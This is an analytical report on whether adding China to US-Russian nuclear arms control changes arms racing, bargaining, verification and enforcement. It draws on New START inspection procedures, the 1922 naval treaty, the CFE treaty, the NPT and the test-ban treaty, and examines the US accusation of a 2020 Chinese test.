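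Matthew Kroenig, in the Atlantic Council's *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity* (2022), finds that since the Cold War the United States, Russia and China have mostly made decisions about nuclear weapons for reasons other than each other's actions. American missiles, submarines and bombers were wearing out and would have needed replacing whatever the country's rivals did. Russia began modernising before either of the others was building up. The United States has not copied Russia's nuclear torpedoes or tried to match its larger stock of short-range weapons. Kroenig also quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, on the Soviet Union: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". China, meanwhile, kept a small force for decades while the superpowers built enormous ones.

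He allows some exceptions. The United States developed a low-yield warhead for its submarine missiles in response to Russian short-range weapons, and Russia seems to have developed its newest types of weapon in response to American missile defences. But if he is right about the rest, k is small, and adding a third state would not necessarily start a race.

His evidence is stronger on why old weapons were replaced than on why numbers stayed down. Treaties limited American and Russian strategic warheads for most of the period he studied, so the two countries had less freedom to react. He also looks mainly at whether nuclear weapons provoke more nuclear weapons, and gives less attention to missile defences and accurate conventional missiles, though Moscow and Beijing complain about both. He expects the United States to need a larger force because of China's build-up. Whether a race follows,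 he writes, will depend on how Russia and China respond to the American expansion. With New START gone, they have more freedom to respond than they did when he wrote.

### Bargaining with a third party

States may fail to agree on restraint even when all of them would prefer it. *Multilateral Arms Races* (Zagare, 2021) treats a three-way race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. In its example, a state that refrains from arming gives up one unit and creates two, which the three states share equally. It gets back only two-thirds of a unit, so it loses by refraining. Yet each state would gain one unit if all three refrained, compared with nothing if all three armed.

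Between two states, a state that showed the same restraint would receive one of the two units of benefit, enough to make up for what it gave up. A third state makes the problem worse here because it takes a share. Lower international tension may not be divided this way. If China dismantled a missile that could reach both Russia and the United States, Russia's relief would not reduce the benefit to the United States. Zagare also cites laboratory experiments in which people cooperated less in three-player games than in two-player versions, and that evidence does not depend on how his example divides the benefits.

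He does find a solution, which starts with two of the states refraining from arming. Each of them gains a third of a unit, while the other state, which goes on arming, gains four-thirds. If it joined them, the total would rise from two units to three, so the pair could offer it five-thirds and still have two-thirds each, twice as much as before. The United States and Britain did something similar when they brought Japan into their battleship limits in 1922. But either member of the pair could also do better by going back to arming before the other state joined, so something else has to keep them both in the agreement. Washington and Moscow had such a partnership in New START. Now that it has expired, they would first have to rebuild it, or another pair would have to form.

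How many states can sustain an agreement depends on the size of the gains and costs. *A Theory of International Co-operation*, an economic analysis of agreements that have to hold without an outside enforcer, finds that three countries are too many for some problems, while 200 are few enough for others.

In theory, an additional party could also make cooperation easier. A state may refuse a profitable deal because its rival would profit more. Suppose a deal gives A three units and B five. If B is A's only rival, A ends up two units behind and may refuse. If a third state, C, is outside the deal, A still falls two units behind B but moves three ahead of C. With ten states outside, A would gain on all ten, and its loss against B would matter even less. The 1963 test ban had some of this appeal for Washington and Moscow because it hindered newer nuclear states more.

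The argument fits the United States, Russia and China poorly. It works best with many states of similar size, where no single rival matters much. Here there are only three, they are unequal, and Russia and China are aligned. Numerical limits also differ from deals that enrich their members, because if the United States and Russia reduced their warheads while China stayed out, China would gain ground. American officials have objected to extending New START for much the same reason.

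### Limits that do not need equal numbers

A treaty could set unequal limits. If the United States and Russia each kept 1,550 deployed warheads and China had three-fifths as many, Japan's share of the battleship limits, China could deploy 930. That is 27 times the 34 it deploys now, but China would be accepting a lower rank by treaty. Russia and China together would have 2,480 warheads to the United States' 1,550. A ratio of two to one to one would give the United States parity with the other two combined, but Russia would have to accept half the American number. Any ratio would also be harder to maintain when one of the three became relatively richer or stronger.

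Under a freeze, each state keeps what it has, so negotiators do not have to choose a ratio. The American and Soviet freeze of 1972 could be unequal because each side led in something. A freeze on strategic warheads alone would offer China no such lead. A freeze that also covered medium-range land-based missiles would let China keep an advantage in Asia, where the United States is only starting to deploy conventional missiles of that type. That would be closer to the 1972 bargain. But the United States left the INF Treaty partly to be free to build those missiles, and China would have to stop well short of the 1,000 warheads the Pentagon expects it to have.

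The three could also limit launchers instead of warheads, perhaps to New START's 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. By Jeffrey Lewis's calculation, China would probably stay under that limit anyway. Each state could choose its own mix of launchers, so China could keep relying mainly on land-based missiles and the United States on submarines. But New START also limited warheads to 1,550, little more than two per launcher. Without a warhead limit, 700 launchers carrying three each would hold 2,100 warheads, and the states could compete by adding more warheads to each launcher, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the 1972 freeze. Russia and China together could also still have up to 1,400 launchers to the United States' 700. The United States could accept that only if it planned to retaliate rather than to match or destroy their launchers.

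The three powers could bargain over missile defences as well as equal numbers. In the invented example above, removing the defences lowers the smallest acceptable ceiling from 1,500 warheads to 1,000. Washington could limit its interceptors in return for Russian and Chinese limits on missiles, as it did with Moscow in 1972. It would still want some protection against North Korea, but a few dozen interceptors are less of an obstacle to a deal now that China has built up its arsenal. Golden Dome is a larger obstacle, because President Trump would have to give up part of it to interest Beijing in the trade.

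Brookings proposes giving up binding ceilings for now. Governments would instead exchange data, declare their planned forces and endorse overall benchmarks to discourage large increases above current levels. Monitoring would check whether a state's forces were consistent with its declared plans, but not verify an exact count. The scheme would cover short-range nuclear weapons and missile defences, and would include Britain and France from the start. Woolf also expects talks on risk reduction to come before any treaty with China. In her account, Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their deployed weapons only after their political relationship had changed, and the treaties were a result of that change.

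Benchmarks avoid the problem of parity because no country has to agree to the same number as the others. But they restrain governments less than a limit would, because a government that expects to want more warheads can include them in its declared plans. China would also have to start by disclosing what it intends to build.

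## What do additional parties do to verification and trust?

If three powers agreed on a limit, each would want a way to check the other two. The fullest working example of such checks, New START, involves only two powers. American and Russian officers inspected each other's nuclear bases for nine years under the treaty, following procedures that built on 15 years of inspections under START I.

### How New START worked

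Twice a year, each government declared how many deployed warheads it had, with separate totals for land-based and submarine missiles and a figure for each missile base open to inspection. The two governments also exchanged the locations and technical details of the weapons covered.

Every missile and heavy bomber had a permanent identifying number. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the owner applied the number with its own technology and reported it to the other side, and inspectors could read it on the weapon. Between declarations, each side notified the other of movements and changes of status. For example, the Arms Control Association's *New START Hits 1,000 Notifications* explains that a notification was required when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country. Moving a missile into storage also required a notification,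 and took its warheads out of the deployed total.

Inspections checked whether the declarations were true. Each country could make 18 a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots and repair plants, according to a fact sheet by the U.S. State Department (2010). Under START I, inspectors confirmed only that a missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to its type. New START required countries to declare how many warheads each missile actually carried, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes as a significant improvement.

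An inspection of a missile base began when up to ten inspectors landed at one of two agreed airports. They wore civilian clothes, and at least two had to speak the host's language. Within four hours the team leader named the base in writing. The host then had one hour to stop all work on the warheads there and keep anything big enough to hold a missile from leaving. The host had to get the inspectors to the base within 24 hours.

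At the base, an escort handed over a list of the number of warheads on each deployed missile, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. If it was in a silo, the escort used a satellite navigation receiver to prove that it was the right silo. The reading had to be within 12 seconds of the declared latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. The host could cover each warhead separately to hide its shape, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the escort said that a covered object was not a warhead, the host could use a neutron detector to show that it was non-nuclear. Inspectors could not take photographs, but they could ask the host to photograph anything in dispute. Both sides kept a copy of the final report.

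Ten Russian inspectors made such a visit to Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota on 23 August 2011. The base had 24 hours' notice and was still recovering from a flood, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START Comes to Minot*.

Counting the warheads on one missile at a time can expose cheating if inspectors choose the missiles at random. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, ten choices would have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and 30 choices over three years would have a 96 per cent chance. The owner would not know in advance which missiles the inspectors would pick, and one false entry would cast doubt on the whole declaration.

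Under New START, the United States and Russia had made 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, or about six a day, by 1 February 2023, according to official totals in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law. Nearly all the inspections took place in the nine years before the pandemic, when the treaty allowed at most 324, so both countries used almost their full allowance. Notifications continued for almost three years after inspections stopped.

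The value of these measures became clearer when Russia suspended its participation and stopped providing data. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states with high confidence that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024, but says it may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large violation but not a small one. The report adds that inspections and declarations would not have removed all uncertainty.

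### Counting pairs

A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The last two columns of the table assume that each state could inspect each of the others 18 times a year.

| States | Pairs | Inspections a year in total | Inspections each state would receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 108 | 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 360 | 72 |
| 9 | 36 | 1,296 | 144 |

Nobody would apply the quota so mechanically. Britain keeps all its nuclear missiles on submarines that share one home port, so it would not need 72 inspections a year. New START also restricted repeat visits to the same site. Several states could send a joint team or share their results. In the example above, if two states each checked ten missiles and pooled their findings, their chance of catching the cheater would rise from 65 to 88 per cent. More parties can therefore make cheating easier to detect, if they believe one another's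 reports.

That condition would be hard for the three biggest nuclear powers to meet. Russia would have little reason to accept an American report on China's missiles, and the United States would have little reason to accept a Russian one.

### What the count leaves out

A government that opens a base to one rival may also be informing that rival's friends. New START's inspectors could not publish what they saw without the host's consent, but a ban on publication does little to stop private briefings between governments. The treaty also let the two sides exchange measurements from up to five missile test flights a year, in equal numbers. Russia could have passed the American measurements to China, which would have given nothing in return. This risk exists whenever a third state is part of the rivalry, even if it hasn't signed the treaty, but a treaty with three members would give each of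 them more to pass on.

Openness also weakens some states more than others. Outsiders do not know how many of China's 350 or so new silos contain missiles, so an attacker would have to aim at all of them. At two warheads per silo, that would take 700 warheads. If inspectors established that only 100 silos were loaded, the attacker would need only 200. The United States would lose little from a similar disclosure, because its land-based missiles have stood in known silos for decades and its submarines would still be hidden at sea.

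The state with the most to lose from inspection may also be the one its rivals most want to inspect. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, which criticises the treaty's verification as much weaker than START I's, argues that cheating brings more leverage as forces shrink. Fifty hidden warheads would add 3 per cent to a force of 1,550 but 25 per cent to a force of 200. China could reasonably object that inspection endangers its ability to retaliate, and the United States could just as reasonably refuse to accept a low Chinese limit without inspection.

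Verification depends on the type of arsenal as well as its size. New START's inspectors counted covered objects on the front of a missile but never had to confirm that any was a real warhead, because a host country gains nothing by declaring more warheads than it has. Nearly all of China's warheads are in storage. To verify a limit on them, inspectors would have to know what was inside a closed container, which no American–Russian treaty has required. The obvious ways to check, such as detailed radiation measurements, could reveal the warhead's design.

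The need to keep weapon designs secret also makes verification harder once the group extends beyond the P5. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to help any other state make nuclear weapons, and that includes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. This rule would limit what the five could show those four countries, or an international inspectorate with staff from countries that have no nuclear weapons.

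Inspectors also need to trust their instruments, and even the United States and Russia insisted on checking each other's radiation detectors. Under the annex to New START, a host that wanted to use its own detector first had to supply one for the other side to buy or examine, with an explanation of the physics. The visitors could partly dismantle the detectors kept at the airport and store them under their own seals. Before an inspection they took two readings of background radiation, and the detector passed if the readings differed by no more than 30 per cent of their average. A country that joined later would have to accept these rules, which two other governments wrote around their own equipment, or reopen the negotiation.

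Most of these difficulties would exist in a treaty between the United States and China alone. China would still have more to lose by revealing which silos are full, its warheads would still be in storage, and its officers would still have no experience of nuclear inspections with the Americans. Those problems come from unequal arsenals and unequal experience. Adding states means more inspections, makes it harder to get everyone to accept the same instruments, and raises concerns about what one government might tell another. On this evidence, inequality is the greater obstacle to verification. In principle, three equal powers with a history of mutual inspection could use most of New START's procedures.

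Albertson responds to the differences by proposing two agreements at once. The United States and Russia would exchange data on their whole arsenals and inspect each other's warhead stores, which goes beyond New START. Meanwhile, all five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate a shallower treaty on sharing information about their holdings, with limited access to one another's sites. He argues that the five would need to trade depth for scope because their forces differ so much and they have little shared experience. He also expects the proposal to expose China as the last holdout. That might put pressure on Beijing, but the Chinese government already regards openness as a concession and would have another reason to suspect a trap. In Kühn and colleagues, an American, a Russian and a Chinese author would begin with contacts between the armed forces and other confidence-building measures,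 and leave most limits for later.

### Common agencies and shared sensors

A common inspection agency would reduce the number of relationships in a large group of states. With nine states, the agency would deal with nine governments, whereas without it 36 pairs of states would each need their own arrangement. With three states, there would be three relationships either way.

The case for an agency among three powers is therefore about trust. Russia, China and the United States would all receive the same report, and none of them would have to rely on inspectors employed by a rival. A state with few technical experts would benefit most. But an agency could not remove China's reason for hiding which silos are loaded, and it would make warhead designs harder to protect. Governments would still have to decide how to respond to a report they did not like.

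Shared sensors avoid some of the objections to inspectors because they can monitor a country from outside its borders. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a network of about 300 stations around the world that detect underground shocks, sound waves and radioactive particles in the air. Every member can use the same data. The network is operating even though the treaty has never come into force.

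Commercial satellites have had a similar effect on the monitoring of missile bases. In the summer of 2021, researchers at an institute in California used pictures from the company Planet to identify about 120 silo sites near Yumen, in north-western China. Within two months other American researchers had found two more silo fields. Previously, a government without spy satellites would have had to take Washington's word for such construction. Now such a government, or a newspaper, could buy the pictures and judge for itself.

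Commercial satellite images showed how many silos China was building, but not which ones would receive missiles. Such images would be a strong check on compliance with a treaty that limited silos. A limit on warheads would still need declarations and inspectors.

### Punishing one party among three

Detecting a violation is only useful if somebody can respond to it. Between two states, the response can be simple. If one breaks the limit, the other stops complying too, and the weapons it adds threaten only the violator. Among three states, those weapons also threaten the third, which did nothing wrong.

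Suppose states A, B and C agree to keep 500 warheads each. C secretly builds 200 more, and when A finds out, it builds 200 more too.

| | A | B | C | Total facing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three keep the limit | 500 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| C cheats | 500 | 500 | 700 | 1,200 |
| A matches C | 700 | 500 | 700 | 1,400 |
| B matches them | 700 | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |

B now faces 400 more warheads, half of them belonging to a state that was only enforcing the agreement. If B then adds 200 of its own, the three states will have added 600 warheads after a violation of 200. With only A and C, the total would have been 400, and no innocent state would have been affected.

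A could try to reassure B that the new warheads were aimed at C, but long-range missiles can change targets quickly, and B would have to plan for a change in A's intentions. Shorter-range missiles sometimes reduce this problem because they may reach one rival and not the other. They do not help much with China and Russia, because American missiles in Japan that could hit Chinese bases could also hit Russia's Pacific coast.

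The American political scientist Kenneth Oye, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), lists the number of players among three conditions that affect whether states cooperate without a higher authority. The others are how much each state stands to gain from cooperating or defecting, and how much it values future dealings. As a group grows, its members have to learn more about one another's interests and behaviour, and it becomes more likely that one of them cares little about the future or cannot tell cooperation from cheating. Retaliation also becomes less effective. Two players can each punish the other by withdrawing cooperation, but in a larger group this hurts everyone, which makes the threat less credible and may cause the whole arrangement to collapse. And since punishing a cheater also hurts the member who does it, each has a reason to leave it to somebody else.

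Oye sees a partial remedy in breaking a large group into smaller ones, though this gives up some of the benefits of wider cooperation. The two-party nuclear treaties were such an arrangement, although the United States and the Soviet Union did not choose it for Oye's reasons. When the United States complained about a Soviet radar, the complaint concerned only two governments, and neither had to consider whether its response would frighten another member.

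Large groups have contributed as much as small ones in some laboratory experiments where people decide how much to pay into a common fund and can then penalise those who pay too little. Contributions hold up because members keep punishing. But a player in these experiments can penalise one free-rider without harming the rest. Arms control lacks a good equivalent, since the most natural punishment for building weapons is to build more of them.

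States do have narrower responses. In 2023, after Russia stopped supplying New START data, the United States withheld its own twice-yearly declaration and then its daily notifications. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) describes these steps as lawful countermeasures. They could be reversed quickly and affected only Russia. In a treaty that also included China, the United States would have had to withhold the data from China too, or keep supplying it and hope that China did not pass it to Russia. Economic sanctions are easier to aim at one country, but the countries imposing them have to agree and bear part of the cost.

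The third state can also strengthen a response by joining it. If A and B agreed in advance to cut trade with C while C exceeded the limit, C would face two opponents, and neither A nor B would need another warhead. This works if A and B both care more about the limit than about their relations with C. Russia and China have no record of putting limits on each other's weapons ahead of their relationship, and Washington would probably be slow to punish Britain or France.

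### Did China test nuclear weapons?

A dispute over nuclear testing involves several of these problems. On 6 February 2026, the American official Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and prepared for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. American officials had expressed concern about activity at China's test site since 2019 but had not reached that conclusion. China's last acknowledged test was in 1996.

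DiNanno gave one date for the alleged testing, 22 June 2020. Eleven days after his speech, Christopher Yeaw released some of the evidence in Washington. A seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, about 450 miles away. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, but independent experts did not immediately agree, as OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported. American officials have put the yield at ten tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's.

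The signal was very weak. China's ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996 registered magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) in California. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times as much ground movement, so the 2020 event shook the ground roughly 1/140 as much as the smallest of those tests. DiNanno said the signal was weak because China had muffled the explosion by "decoupling". *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, describes decoupling as setting off the device in a containment vessel inside an underground cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. The method is real, but it makes the accusation hard to disprove, because an observer would expect a faint signal from either a hidden test or a minor natural event.

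Beijing called the US allegation of a covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020 unfounded. The Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring network said the data were insufficient to confirm an explosion, according to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*. PISM's analysts noted that no other government had confirmed the allegation, though they thought it fitted earlier speculation by outside experts. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, looked for evidence in images of the site. Satellite images can show tunnels, drilling and vehicles, but not the yield of an underground experiment. The public evidence is therefore compatible with a very small Chinese test but does not establish that one took place. The United States may have better intelligence that it has not released.

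The station in Kazakhstan belongs to the shared network, so all sides could examine the same recording. It showed where the shock came from and how large it was, but not what caused it. The test ban treaty lets any member request an inspection on the ground to determine the cause, and 30 of the 51 members of its executive council must approve the inspection. But these inspections can't happen until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by the United States and China, among others. Neither has ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

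If the United States resumed testing to punish China, it would face the difficulty in the three-state example, because Russia would probably follow. PISM's analysts already see a greater risk that the United States and Russia will both resume testing. China might even gain. It has conducted 45 known tests and the United States more than 1,000, so Chinese weapons designers probably have more to learn from new ones. The American government has also accused Russia of secret tests, based on a disputed 2019 assessment, which makes Russia unlikely to join it in putting pressure on China.

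The remaining forum is the P5 process, which has no authority to investigate. On 1 May 2026 France, Britain and the United States proposed that the five discuss better monitoring of nuclear tests, including ways to detect explosions of any size. Officials from all five met in New York in the week of 5 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), but no government has publicly described the result.

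Washington has also explored a two-party solution. CNN reported on 6 October that the Trump administration had discussed reciprocal visits to test sites with China, and that China had proposed visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. If the Americans could install instruments at Lop Nur and the Chinese could do the same at the American site in Nevada, each side could detect much smaller explosions than it can from hundreds of miles away. After the CNN report, Yeaw repeated the accusation at a public event at the United Nations and argued that nobody could verify a ban on explosions of every size with the existing system. Several diplomats described his presentation as "confrontational". Three days after the report, senior Chinese officials denied having proposed reciprocal visits.

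## Have several powers ever accepted common limits?

Five powers limited their battleships by treaty from 1922 to 1936, and 22 states agreed in 1990 to limit tanks and other conventional weapons in Europe. Both treaties set numerical limits and led governments to scrap a great many weapons, so such limits are possible among several powers. Neither treaty covered nuclear weapons, and both broke down after a major member stopped accepting the limits set for it.

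### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning more battleships than they could comfortably afford. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, invited eight other governments to Washington in November 1921 to discuss navies and the future of China. The participants had generally been on the winning side (1914-1918-online, *Washington Conference 1921-1922*, 2021). The Netherlands, which had been neutral, also attended, but Germany and Soviet Russia did not.

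Hughes opened the conference by proposing that the three largest navies build no battleships for ten years and scrap 66 of the ships they had or were building. He based each country's share on its existing strength, including part-built ships, which gave the United States and Britain 500,000 tons each and Japan 300,000. British governments had once wanted a navy as strong as the next two combined. If all three powers had insisted on the same, no limit could have satisfied them. But Britain was in debt and could not outbuild the United States, and by 1921 it was willing to accept equality.

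Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American total instead of 60. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's if Japan had 70 per cent, and 1.67 times as strong if it had 60. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if it had to. Japan did accept it, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications in most of their western Pacific possessions, including the Philippines and Guam. An American fleet fighting near Japan would therefore have no major base nearby.

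Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that his country would benefit from a smaller American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. Without a treaty, the United States could have built far more than five ships for every three of Japan's.

France wanted 350,000 tons but accepted 175,000, the same as Italy, and refused to limit submarines or smaller warships. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list. To compensate, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain was allowed to build two, according to the hobby site Naval Gazing (2018). The treaty text published by the British foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924), gives final totals of 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 for France and Italy. Histories usually give the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, which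 fits Hughes's original figure of 500,000 tons, but the final totals work out at 5:5:3:1.67:1.67.

The United States gave up 13 ships it had begun, converted two of them into aircraft carriers and sank the unfinished battleship *Washington* as a target. The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told one another the size of new ships and relied on naval attachés and the press to spot anything else. Nobody could hide a battleship, but understating a ship's tonnage was easier, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers over the permitted size.

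Apart from a separate limit on aircraft carriers, the treaty counted only ships above 10,000 tons or with guns larger than eight inches. Navies could have as many smaller ships as they liked, and they began to build cruisers up to the size limit. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this because Britain wanted many small cruisers and the United States wanted fewer large ones. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept that part. All five powers agreed not to start replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936, although France and Italy could still build some tonnage they had not used (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

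Many Japanese officers had never accepted the 60 per cent limit. The prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, agreed to the London limits against the objections of the naval staff. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the next year. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, and by 1934 its government was demanding the same total as the United States and Britain. Both countries refused because they had to spread their fleets over several oceans, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific.

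Japan gave notice of withdrawal that December. Under the treaty's terms, notice from one member ended it for all five, and it expired at the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and France agreed on a weaker replacement that limited the size of battleships but not their number. Japan then built the *Yamato*, which at 64,000 tons was almost twice the old limit for a single ship.

The treaty had prevented a battleship race for most of the time it was in force, even though Japan faced two navies with more than three times its tonnage combined. Japan could accept this while it did not expect to fight both and while distance and the ban on new bases made up for some of the difference. The ratio had to remain acceptable to governments with different aims, and by 1934 the Japanese government was planning to dominate East Asia.

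### Two blocs in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in November 1990, set limits for 22 states by treating them as two groups: the 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. Negotiators therefore did not have to find a balance for each of the 231 possible pairs of states. Each group could have 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with equal ceilings also set for armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The members of each group then divided its totals among themselves. No country could have more than about a third of the two groups' combined total of each weapon, which for tanks meant 13,300.

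Grouping countries into two alliances made equality simple, but it was not enough to produce a treaty. Earlier talks between the same alliances lasted from 1973 to 1989 without an agreement, partly because they could not agree on how many troops the Soviet Union and its allies had in central Europe. The new talks succeeded after Gorbachev accepted much larger cuts on the eastern side.

Members exchanged detailed data and inspected one another's bases, and by the end of 1995 they had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons. The Soviet Union looked for ways around the limits, as the navies had done. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. It then transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed their equipment was exempt, but dropped the claim in 1991 when other governments objected.

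The treaty survived the dissolution of the Warsaw Pact in July 1991 and of the Soviet Union that December, both before it had taken effect. In May 1992 the Soviet successor states in the treaty area, apart from the Baltic countries, divided the Soviet allowance. Russia's share was 6,400 tanks, about half. The treaty eventually had 30 members, still divided into the original two groups.

The grouping became a problem when former eastern members joined NATO. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined in 1999, with a combined allowance of about 3,500 tanks. Moving that allowance to NATO's side would have changed the equal ceilings of 20,000 to about 23,500 for the west and 16,500 for the rest. In November 1999 the members signed a revised treaty that replaced the bloc ceilings with national ones, but the NATO countries would not ratify it while Russian troops stayed in Georgia and Moldova.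 Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023, and NATO then suspended the treaty.

The limits themselves were rarely the main problem, since most European armies were shrinking below them anyway. Russia objected to NATO's enlargement and to rules on where it could station its own forces. A treaty between blocs therefore needs a way to deal with members that change sides, preferably without requiring every government to approve a new treaty.

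### The unequal bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty avoids the problem of ratios by allowing five members to have nuclear weapons and forbidding them to all other members. It counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The other members agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for promises that they would have access to civilian nuclear technology and that the five would pursue disarmament in good faith. They also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the five do not have to submit their weapons to inspection.

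The five had an obvious interest in this arrangement, but China and France joined only in 1992, according to MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026*. Three years later the members extended the treaty indefinitely. Many non-nuclear states would have preferred a fixed period, since the need for renewal gave them some influence over the five. They settled for promises that included a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996.

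The treaty has probably helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine, although American security guarantees also gave allies such as Germany and Japan less reason to build bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The treaty continued for its other members, whereas the naval treaty had ended for all its members when one left.

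The IAEA can inspect and report, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed violations, and the case went to the Security Council. Enforcement depends on the council's permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that sanctions work better when several powers join in, because the target has fewer places to buy materials and sell goods. Russia and China once supported pressure on Iran and North Korea, but both now resist it.

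Several powers have also accepted a complete ban that applies equally to all members. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members, including all five recognised nuclear powers. They must destroy their chemical weapons and admit international inspectors. The earlier ban on biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with a large secret programme until defectors revealed it, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Inspections do not guarantee compliance either, since Syria used chemical weapons while under inspection.

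### When one country can stop everyone

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

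The list was meant to ensure that no important country could stay outside the ban and continue testing, but it gave each of the 44 a veto. If each state had a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10 per cent. If 40 were enough, it would be about 93 per cent. In reality, some governments are waiting for others, which makes a unanimous rule even harder to satisfy. But a test ban that took effect without the United States, Russia and China would be worth much less.

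India objected to being on the list and blocked the text in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. The treaty's supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. India could still block the treaty's entry into force.

Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons since 1996. The Arms Control Association reports that 188 states have signed the treaty, including the United States, but that the American mission to the UN recently called the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Washington has accused Russia and China of small secret tests. If the accusations are true, they weaken the case for relying on restraint without a treaty in force, but North Korea would still be the only country to have set off a large nuclear explosion this century.

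A proposed ban on producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons has not reached the stage of a draft treaty. The Conference on Disarmament agreed in 1995 on terms for negotiating one, but its 65 members make decisions only by consensus. China at one time wanted parallel talks on weapons in space, and the United States said in 2004 that nobody could verify a ban effectively. In May 2009 the conference adopted a programme of work that included negotiations. Pakistan then blocked the programme and has remained the main opponent since.

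Pakistan argues that a halt to production would leave India permanently ahead in bomb material, and wants a treaty to cover existing stocks too. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have large stocks and have announced that they no longer produce bomb material, so a ban would change little for them. Supporters of a ban could negotiate in another forum, but Pakistan would not have to join, and its production is one of those they most want to stop.

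### Seventeen years of P5 talks

The five recognised nuclear powers have their own forum. The NPT Briefing Book's *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament (CBND)* (2026) collects their statements, beginning with a conference in London in September 2009. The powers planned to build confidence by comparing definitions, nuclear doctrines and experience of verification.

The five agreed on a common framework for national reports, and in 2015 they published the first edition of a glossary of nuclear terms, prepared by a working group that China led. American and Russian officials briefed the others on how New START worked, the United States showed them its centre for exchanging missile notifications, and in 2014 the group visited China's data centre for the test ban. These activities gave Chinese officials some familiarity with nuclear verification but did not limit any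 weapons.

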